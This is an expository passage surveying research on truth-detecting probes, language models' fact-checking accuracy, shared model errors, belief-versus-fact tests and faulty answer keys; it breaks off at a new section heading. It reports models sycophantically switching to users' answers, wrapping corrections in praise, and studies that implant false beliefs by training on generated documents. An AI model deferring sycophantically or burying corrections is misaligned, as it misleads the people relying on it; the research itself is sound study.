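Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) answered the objection by studying sentences with and without "not" together. They found two directions: a general one that follows truth in both kinds of sentence, and one that reverses when "not" appears. Poulis and colleagues show that the balance between them depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation in activations related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Probes trained only on sentences without "not"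 got nearly every negated sentence backwards at layers 4 to 10, but classified both kinds well in the middle layers. So the failure on negation doesn't show that models lack a general signal for truth, but a perfect score on simple sentences is poor evidence that a probe has found one.

Other changes to the statements still make probes less accurate. A probe trained on simple sentences about cities worked when two such sentences were joined by "and", but not on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but along a different direction. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, also did much worse on sums with two or three.

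Even adding an instruction can change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. A researcher therefore couldn't rely on a probe trained only on bare sentences to tell whether a model represented the correct boiling point while writing a recipe.

### Fiction and lies

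Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth also work on others, using five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. They mainly used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on sentences such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" could also separate true from false sentences about *The Lord of the Rings*.

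That result is weaker evidence than it seems. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true of the story, and most readers would take it that way, but no such ring exists. The model could only have learned about it from books and from people discussing them. If a direction treats this sentence like the one about boiling water, it may reflect what well-known texts say rather than what is true of the world.

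Ying and colleagues also tested the probes on two kinds of lie. One was *sycophancy*, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them after a message in which the user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and gave a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes for the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these cases. But a switch may not be a lie, because an expert's opinion is evidence. The model might now represent the user's answer as true, in which case the probe would be right not to flag it.

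For the other kind of lie, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expected false statements, so the researchers counted *true* statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would get these cases backwards and score close to 0, while one that tracked the expected answer would score close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither.

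Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of truth and lie together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that some truth directions in models are very general and others apply to only one subject. They also raise the possibility that the general direction is a mixture of narrower ones that training has added together. To test whether models use these directions, they pushed a smaller model's activations along them while it answered factual questions. The subject-specific directions made correct answers about 5% more probable relative to wrong ones on average, while the general direction made them about 7% less probable. These effects are small, and the general direction may be more useful for monitoring a model than for making it truthful.

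The choice of training sentences matters a great deal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception on statements from characters who contradict the facts. All eight are linear, like the probe in the formula above, and the paper treats the test mainly as a comparison of their training data.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two possible answers classifies "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as either true or false, although both places are invented. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added "neither" as a third answer. They tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, including many with invented names.

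Their method first trains three probes, each of which separates one class (true, false or neither) from the other two. It looks at every token in a sentence instead of only the last, because "The city of Riga is in" is not yet true or false, and "Latvia" settles it. It then turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = e^(z(k)) / (e^(z(true)) + e^(z(false)) + e^(z(neither))),

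where z(k) is the rescaled score for class k. A final step, *conformal prediction*, gives a set of possible labels that will contain the reference label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with two labels in it signals that the probe is uncertain.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let three older kinds of probe withhold a verdict, but these still often confidently classed invented statements as true or false. The new method did better, including on topics that it had not seen in training. Its results also suggested that truth and falsehood are not simply opposite ends of one line. The directions for "true" and "false" effectively spanned 1.93 dimensions out of a possible 2, whereas exactly opposite directions would span only one.

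The researchers then pushed a model's activations along the "true" direction just before the word that would complete a statement. This made correct completions more probable relative to random ones by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for Marks and Tegmark's simpler probe.

It is less clear what the "neither" signal represents. Every statement in that class contains made-up words, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar words. A person who knows there is no city called Staakess might also reasonably call a statement about it false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are only a substitute for things a model doesn't know.

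They also criticise earlier researchers for assuming that human labels match what a model has learned. For example, the statement that Bissau is in Congo is false, but a model that has never come across Bissau has no reason to represent the statement as false. Their own method is partly open to the same criticism, because conformal prediction's guarantee applies to the reference labels, which also came from people and databases.

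*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a probe's boundary between true statements and all others moves when the definition of truth changes. The researchers trained the probe, then relabelled some invented or fictional statements as true and trained it again. In a revised version with 21 models, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, the share of genuinely true statements that the first probe accepted and the second rejected was less than 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings.

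In a parallel experiment, Dies and colleagues placed 100 of the relabelled statements before a question asking models whether a true statement was correct. The models were much less stable. After reading about invented cities, the typical model stopped accepting just over half of the true statements about real cities that it had previously accepted. After reading about fictional cities such as Bikini Bottom, it stopped accepting 17–27%.

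The two experiments change different things, so together they don't show that models' internal representations stay stable while their answers change. Relabelling changes only the classifier. The model and its input stay the same, so the activations for "Surat is in India" do too. Putting a hundred strange sentences in the prompt may change the activations themselves. A fairer comparison would apply the original probe while the model was reading those sentences.

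### Evidence from likelihoods

Instead of training a probe, researchers can use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compare how probable the words of a claim are after a phrase describing a factual statement and after one describing a non-factual statement. If q₁ and q₀ are these two probabilities, the evidence for the claim is

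E = log q₁ − log q₀,

and the probability that it is true is σ(E + α), where α depends on how common true claims are. When half of the claims are true, α is 0. In practice, Srey and colleagues divide the logarithms by the number of tokens and average over five pairs of phrases, so the result is only an approximation.

Suppose the claim's average log probability per token is −2.0 after the "factual" phrase and −2.4 after the other. Then E is 0.4, which gives the claim a 60% probability of being true. An unusual place name would make the claim less probable after both phrases, and subtracting removes this shared effect. A false claim about Paris therefore needn't score higher than a true one about Ouagadougou just because Paris is a more common name.

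Srey and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The table shows results for five of the languages. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the probabilities the method gives and the share of statements that are true, so lower is better.

| Language | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.14 |
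| German | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Thai | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.06 |

The method looks best calibrated in the languages where it is worst at telling true from false. This can happen because a method that always answers "50%" has no calibration error when half of the claims are true, even though it can't tell which ones are. The good calibration also depends on knowing what share of the claims are true. When 90% of the claims belonged to one class and Srey and colleagues left α at 0, the calibration error rose to about 0.4.

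The average AUROC across all eight languages was 0.69, the same as for a method that asks the model whether a claim is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". The likelihoods don't seem to provide much information beyond what can be learned by asking the model directly.

Translating a claim into Hindi doesn't change whether it is true, so a signal that weakens in translation depends on more than truth. Srey and colleagues trained one model to give Hindi claims the same evidence score as their English translations, without labels showing which claims were true. Its AUROC on new Hindi statements rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English. The model evidently contained relevant information that it wasn't using in Hindi. But this training would also copy any misconception from English into Hindi.

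### Truth, common belief or the labels

Most of these studies use true statements like "Paris is in France", which most texts agree with and any labeller would mark as true. A probe that scores well on them could be tracking truth, agreement with most texts, or labellers' judgements.

To establish what a probe measures, researchers need cases in which the possibilities, such as truth and what most texts say, give different answers. Suppose a test contains 1,000 statements, ten of which concern misconceptions that most texts repeat. A probe that tracks truth could get all 1,000 right, while one that tracks what most texts say would get 990. Few researchers would notice the difference, since probes also make ordinary mistakes. On a test made up entirely of such misconceptions, the first probe would score 100% and the second 0%. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about models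 instructed to give a particular answer.

Probes may also be detecting plausibility rather than truth. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trains probes to distinguish likely from unlikely continuations in texts unrelated to facts, then tests them on true and false statements. If these probes do well, the test can't show that other probes have found anything more than plausibility.

One study did separate truth from what texts say, by changing the texts that models were trained on. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama models, usually one at a time. One was that cakes bake best at 450 °F rather than the usual 350 °F. Their most successful method was to train the model on ordinary web pages along with 40,000 generated documents in which the claim was true, such as news articles and textbook passages.

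Models trained in this way acted on many of the claims. They used the wrong temperature for baking a cake when writing software for an oven, and defended it over several rounds of argument with another model. The researchers also applied a probe trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. For most of the claims, it classed the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The probe was therefore tracking what the model had read rather than what was true.

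Training was less successful for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The probe classed fewer of these as true, and a model that used the cube law in physics problems could still identify it as an error in someone else's text. The earlier result therefore doesn't mean that probes only measure how often texts repeat a claim. A claim that conflicts with the rest of what a model has learned seems to be harder to implant, however many documents support it.

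When Slocum and colleagues only told a model that a claim was true, in a persuasive message at the start of the conversation, the probe usually classed the claim as true as well. These models often abandoned the claim when challenged, so the probe's classification did not show whether a model would defend a claim or soon drop it.

A more demanding probe did find a difference. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing, and searched for a single direction that would separate true from false across all 60. The probe identified most of the implanted false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected traces of the generated documents' wording rather than disbelief by the model,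 because those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

Implanted claims distinguish truth from what the training texts say, but researchers would need other items, such as the three below, to distinguish both from what the labellers believe. All three are false, and the last two columns show whether the training texts would present them as true and whether the labellers would mark them as true.

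| Claim and setting | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| "People use only 10% of their brains", with labels from neuroscientists | true | false |
| "The Earth is closest to the Sun in July", with labels from people who think distance explains the seasons | false | true |
| "Humans have 48 chromosomes", with texts and labels from before 1956 | true | true |

A probe that tracks truth would reject all three claims. One that tracks texts would reject only the claim about the Sun, and one that tracks the labellers' beliefs would reject only the claim about brains. The test would also need true statements that sound wrong, such as "The Earth is closest to the Sun in January", because a probe could otherwise pass by rejecting anything that sounds odd.

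Such items are hard to choose. Famous misconceptions often appear in text next to a correction, so a model might learn that the 10% claim is false from the many articles that call it a myth. Less famous misconceptions, which people repeat but seldom correct, would be a better test. For claims that science has overturned, the model's training data must end before the discovery. A current model was trained on texts that give the correct number of human chromosomes, 46, so a correct verdict from a probe would show only that those texts include the correct number.

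A student in 1950 would also have got the number of chromosomes wrong. A fairer test would use a false claim that most texts of the time accepted, but that a careful reader could have doubted because of measurements reported in a few of them. If a probe classed that claim as false, the model would have done more than absorb the majority view.

Researchers could also train two probes on the same statements with different labels. They would label the statements for one probe with verdicts checked against measurements and records, and for the other with what most people believe, then test both on new misconceptions. If the first probe rejected the misconceptions and the second accepted them, the activations would contain information about both truth and popular belief, and the training labels would determine which one a probe detected.

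## How well do language models judge claims?

Most people who ask a language model about a claim see only its answer, not its activations. A simple way to test these answers is to give a model claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated and count how often its verdict matches theirs.

### Matching PolitiFact

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims from PolitiFact's archive for 2007 to 2024. For each claim, a model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not enough information".

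The researchers mainly report *macro F1*, which starts from two figures for each rating. *Precision* (P) is the share of the model's uses of the rating that match PolitiFact's. *Recall* (R) is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model also finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose PolitiFact rates 100 claims "Half True", and a model uses that rating 50 times, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.53. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings.

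Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. PolitiFact rated 31% of these claims "False", so answering "False" every time would match its ratings 31% of the time, compared with only 27% for GPT-4o working from memory. But always answering "False" gives a macro F1 of just 0.08, while GPT-4o scores 0.26.

The table gives macro F1 for four models and for related versions with extra help. The reasoning versions are separate models from the same companies (o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking).

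| Model | From memory | Reasoning version | With web search | With curated summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | – | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helped a little in some cases and not at all in others. This is unsurprising if the models were missing facts, since a model that has not stored how a senator voted in 2011 cannot work it out by reasoning.

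Web search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score, but the Google models did slightly worse with it. DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from search as moderate, which fits neither company's results. The Google models almost never cited a web page, so they may hardly have used the search tool. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers, and a system that finds and repeats PolitiFact's rating will match it without checking the claim.

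The same problem affects the best results. For the last column, the researchers had an older model, GPT-3.5, summarise PolitiFact's articles. They then gave each model the six summaries most similar to the claim, and the right one was among them 98% of the time. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment can't support the claim about reasoning, because a model could score well by finding the relevant summary and copying its verdict. Supplying the evidence without the verdict would be a better test of reasoning. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, couldn't reliably copy the verdict either, and reached only 0.38.

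The scores from memory, by contrast, probably make the models look worse than they were. The prompts named the speaker but not the date of the claim, and "unemployment is 10.5%" can't be judged without a date. Reasonable people can also disagree about where a claim falls on PolitiFact's scale. In Chloe Lim's study, *The Washington Post*'s fact-checkers matched PolitiFact's ratings only about 64% of the time, though a match rate of 27% is still far below that. Models do better when the question is simpler. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work by Emma Hoes and others in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims after the researchers reduced the scale to true and false.

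The models also rarely answered that they lacked information. They gave a verdict on about 90% of claims, often even when the right summary was missing from the six they had received.

DeVerna and colleagues report that the sources GPT models cited through web search were rated highly reliable but leaned left. They measured leaning by who shared links to a site on Twitter, so a site that mostly Democrats share counts as left-leaning even if its reports are accurate and neutral. The measure therefore can't show that the models' verdicts were biased. The researchers leave open whether the pattern comes from the models, the search tools or a correlation between accuracy and political leaning in the news media.

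The newest model in this study dates from March 2025, so these scores are not estimates of what current models can do.

### Agreement without an answer key

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports a 2026 test of newer models by Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform. Lenz gave 1,000 recent claims from its users to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. All five could search the web, and the prompt included the date. They rated each claim "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False". Nobody had established the correct verdicts, so the study measures how far the models agree and cannot show how often they are right.

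The five models disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims with usable answers. The table shows how far apart the two most distant verdicts were.

| Largest gap between two verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 37% |
| One step, such as "True" and "Mostly True" | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps | 75 | 8% |
| Four steps ("True" and "False") | 34 | 3% |

Lenz's headline figure of 63% disagreement therefore includes many claims that four models labelled "True" and one labelled "Mostly True". It is also high because five judges have more chances to differ than two. If we average Lenz's figures for the ten pairs of models, two models agreed on a label about 63% of the time. This is close to the 64% agreement between PolitiFact and the *Post*, though the claims were different and the comparison is rough.

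The study also reports *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure of inter-rater agreement that works for more than two judges and treats a large gap as worse than a small one. Its formula is

α = 1 − D(o) / D(e),

where D(o) is the observed disagreement and D(e) is the disagreement expected by chance. The models' alpha was 0.77, so they disagreed less than a quarter as much as chance would predict. They broadly ranked the claims in the same order of truth but often put the boundaries between labels in different places.

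Gemini used one of the three middle labels for about 16% of claims, while Sonar used them for about 56%. The two agreed on 49% of claims, the lowest rate for any pair. Some of the difference between them could disappear if both applied the same standard for what counts as a minor omission.

Disagreement between models limits their average accuracy. Gemini and Sonar differed on 51% of claims. If every claim has one correct label, at least one of them was wrong each time they differed, so their average accuracy could be at most about 75%. Agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, because five models can all give the same wrong answer. The limit is also less meaningful for claims that could reasonably be labelled either "Mostly True" or "Mixed". But where one model answered "True" and another "False", at least one of them made a serious mistake, unless the claim had two readings.

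Lenz did not let the models abstain. It argues that a refusal is no use to someone checking a claim, and that models could express doubt by giving a low confidence score. They seldom gave low scores, and 76% of the scores were 9 or 10 out of 10. But when there is too little evidence either way, "I can't tell" may be the only grounded answer, and the study would have recorded a guess instead. Claude Fable 5 also returned no valid answer for 145 claims. Most of these were replaced with answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which the study still lists as Fable 5's.

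### The same mistakes

Taking a majority vote among several models, instead of relying on one, helps only if the models make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the majority answer will be wrong too.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. They used the results of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time. On the second, where most questions had nine wrong options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

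Random choice is a low standard for comparison because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of the people who get a question wrong choose one option and 15% choose each of the other two, any two of them will agree about 54% of the time, even with no contact or sources in common. The 60% figure therefore doesn't prove that models share mistakes because developers build them in similar ways.

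Pairs of models agreed more on their wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less varied than the list of names suggests.

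In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes to mean that the group collectively "knows" the answers. The figure is weak evidence for this, because 15 people guessing independently on a test with four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

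Shared mistakes also distort research in which one model grades another. If both models wrongly answer that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July, the grader will mark that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues tested this by scoring other models against one model's answers. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underestimated stronger ones because it marked some of their correct answers wrong.

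### Whether a claim is true and whether someone believes it

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of whether language models can distinguish what is true from what someone believes. A doctor whose patient believes that a vaccine caused his illness, for example, needs to know both whether it did and that the patient thinks so. The version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24 models and 13,000 questions.

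Models did well when asked only whether a claim was true. According to *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press summary of the article of the same title, newer models (GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later) were right about 91.1% of true claims and 91.5% of false ones. Older models were right about 84.8% and 71.5%, so they were more inclined to accept claims as true.

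In another task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a belief when X was false than when it was true. James Zou, who led the research with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. If he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

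The models corrected false beliefs when they should have acknowledged them. Some press coverage, including Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, wrongly reported that the models had failed to correct the beliefs.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, suggest this happened because the models were judging the claim instead of the user's belief. They gave KaBLE's first-person task to ten models with publicly available weights, using 500 true and 500 false claims, and also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "I vaguely remember", models accepted the user's statement 50 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. With "I believe", the difference was 28 points. With "I seriously doubt", they accepted the statement 14 points more often when the claim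 was false. We would expect this pattern if the models were often reporting their own view of the claim.

The models' written reasoning supports this. In 43% of a sample, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When it was false, models that did this gave the right answer about the user's belief only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. This is a correlation, and something about a particular question might have caused both the checking and the mistake, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. The table shows how often models correctly acknowledged a false belief, averaged over four expressions ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain").

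| Instruction about checking the claim | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Must check | 37.2% |
| May check | 56.8% |
| Must not check | 80.7% |

The last figure could be misleading. The right answer is always "yes", so an instruction that merely made models more likely to say "yes" would also raise the score. To address this, Nguyen and Salim ran another experiment in which they reduced the weight a model gave to the words of the claim while answering. Llama 3.1 8B then acknowledged 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%. When it was asked whether the same false claims were true, its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not simply started agreeing with everything. But the other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

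KaBLE's published title, that language models "cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact", claims more than these results show. The newer models were good at telling true claims from false ones and at attributing false beliefs to other people. For statements such as "Mary believes that…", their accuracy fell by only 1.6% when the belief was false. A model that couldn't tell belief from fact should have had as much trouble with Mary's false beliefs as with the user's. Nguyen and Salim's results suggest that models can often make the distinction but fail to do so when users describe their own beliefs. However, they tested different models from those in KaBLE, and about a fifth of the answers were still wrong after they forbade checking.

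The question is also odd, because people rarely state a belief and immediately ask whether they hold it. A listener might reasonably suspect that they want to know if they are right, and answer that instead. Many of Pew's respondents seem to have made a similar substitution when sorting factual statements from opinions. A model that does this in a medical interview could still cause harm. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School recommends that a system first register what the speaker thinks and only then check it.

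### Correcting a user in passing

The models tested in KaBLE corrected people who hadn't asked to be corrected. But when a false claim comes up in a request for something else, models often don't correct it clearly enough.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into false statements. They asked the models directly whether a statement was true, wrote as a student who wanted search terms for studying it, or wrote as a professor who wanted academic papers about it. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then labelled the phrases in the responses that rejected or affirmed the statement, and native speakers checked a sample of the labels.

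The models objected in some way to 65% of the false statements from students and professors. Most models did so less often than when they were simply asked whether the statement was true. They were therefore failing to mention errors that they could often identify, which is a failure in deciding what to assert. They also objected less to statements that the user attributed to a textbook than to those attributed to a friend. Some deference to textbooks is sensible because they are usually right, but it is hard to justify when the model would reject the same statement if asked about it directly.

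The objections were often hard to spot. Typically, fewer than half contained an explicit refutation, such as "this is false". The rest used only softer phrases, such as saying that a view "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Across all the replies to students and professors, 29% combined an objection with praise or confirmation, and the praise tended to come first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of such mixed replies was 60%.

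To test how readers interpreted such replies, the researchers showed them to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. Participants rated a false statement for accuracy, read a reply, chose search terms they would use and rated the statement again. English speakers judged the statement inaccurate in 47% of their final ratings after reading explicit refutations, and in 29% after reading indirect objections. The figures for German speakers were almost the same, at 44% and 29%.

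So more than half of the ratings did not reflect even a plain correction. The replies averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which contained an objection, and the participants were looking for search terms. A student preparing for an exam might read more carefully. In the Chinese results, by contrast, ratings improved significantly only when the reply affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly. This might reflect a cultural difference in how people read criticism. But the Chinese speakers were also more educated than the others, and if the groups were equal in size, each combination of language and type of reply had only 25 participants.

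Models objected more often when the researchers started the models' replies with "Wait a minute". Some models also challenged more true statements, so part of the improvement may have come from response bias rather than better discernment.

### When the answer key is wrong

Apart from the Lenz study, all of these tests depend on reference labels, and those labels contain errors too.

In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that soon became a standard test of models' factual recall. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised it in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed repetitive questions (119 of them asked when various Colombian towns were founded) and balanced the topics, which left 1,218. They then compared the sources for each answer and dropped 12% of the remaining questions, 101 because they were ambiguous or had sources supporting different answers, and 44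 because their numerical answers couldn't be reconciled. They also corrected some answers and replaced single numbers with acceptable ranges. For example, any longitude between 33.7586 and 33.8022 degrees now counts as correct for Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi.

Over these steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 out of 100, though the model had not changed. The 12% probably overstates the problem in the original test, because in the earlier stages Haas and colleagues favoured keeping questions that three leading models had all got wrong. Three good models may fail the same question because the answer key is wrong, so this selection would have raised the share of bad questions.

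*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires Wikipedia to support every answer in one of its tests. This is a fair way to measure what a model has absorbed from its training text, but if Wikipedia has an error, a model that gives the right answer loses a mark.

Such errors also occur in tests written by experts. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that specialists wrote and vetted, some of which would take a researcher days to solve. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42%. The organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores rose afterwards but the ranking of models stayed much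 the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post.

Errors in a test's answer key lower the scores of good judges more than those of bad ones. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a judge who always knows the truth will score about 95%. A model that scores 98% must have reproduced some of the errors, perhaps because the test and its answers were in its training data. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore be a reason for suspicion.

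Wrong answer keys could also explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that better models share more errors. Both of their leaderboards use questions from MMLU, and *Pushback in a Haystack* notes that some of MMLU's answers are wrong. Suppose two strong models are both marked wrong on 100 questions. On 30 of these, the key is wrong and both models gave the true answer. On the other 70, both models were wrong and each chose at random among three wrong options. Their answers would match on about 53% of the 100 questions. Two weak models both marked wrong on 600 questions, including the same 30, would match on at most about 37%. Wrong keys can't be the whole explanation, though, because nearly every pair of models that Kim and colleagues examined, including the weak ones, agreed more than random choice would predict.

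Questions where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key are a good place to look for mistakes in the key. The models might all be making the same mistake, so a person still has to check. A mathematician can check a FrontierMath problem by working through the solution again, but someone checking a claim that PolitiFact rated "Half True" would have to decide how misleading the claim was, even after checking the evidence.

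## Can training teach an assistant to separate true from false when its teachers err?

Developers use reference labels in training as well as in tests. A wrong label makes a test score slightly misleading, but in training it can make the model itself worse, because training rewards the model for matching the label.

### Where the training signal comes from

Developers can get a signal about truth from several sources, and each lets some mistakes through.

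| Source | What training rewards | A mistake that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Existing text | Matching what people wrote | A myth that many people repeat |
| Ratings by ordinary people | Answers that raters approve of | A confident error that the rater doesn't notice |
| Labels from experts | Matching the experts' verdicts | An error common to the whole profession, such as 48 human chromosomes before 1956 |
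| Automatic checks against documents | Claims that the documents support | A misprint in a newspaper, such as 44% unemployment |
| Mechanical tests of programs and calculations | Answers that pass the tests | A program that fails on inputs nobody tested |

Developers combine these sources, so one may catch errors that another misses. For example, a rater who knows that people use more than 10% of their brains will mark down an answer that says otherwise. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report that training on human feedback has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers.

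### Errors that accurate text would still cause

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that a language model would produce plausible falsehoods, or *hallucinations*, even if all its training text were true. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their argument links producing statements to classifying them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. We can use a language model to sort them by calling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

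error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is how often the model generates a falsehood, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model generates the statements above the threshold and how often they occur in real text.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. Its misclassification rate is 50% because half of the test dates are true, and δ is 0 because no date is above the threshold. The formula implies that the model generates a wrong date at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%. If a model knew 80% of the birthdays people asked about and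 had no information on the rest, it would misclassify about 10% of the test and generate a wrong date about 20% of the time.

A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text poorly, and the first stage of training rewards imitation. That stage also tends to make δ small.

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a text leaves out. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, roughly 20% of further birthdays will be missing from it, and a calibrated model should get at least about that many wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays it has seen once, but their number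 indicates how many it has never seen.

"At least 20%" is an approximation for very large training sets. The exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million examples, but under 8% with a million.

Missing facts don't explain every error. Models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications appear in many places. They also miscount letters. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to models representing the material badly.

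The theory also does little to explain how a model could correct errors in its training texts. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore doesn't count as hallucinating when it repeats an error from Wikipedia. The 2025 version allows any division of statements into valid ones and errors, but assumes that the training text contains no errors.

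### What a reward model learns

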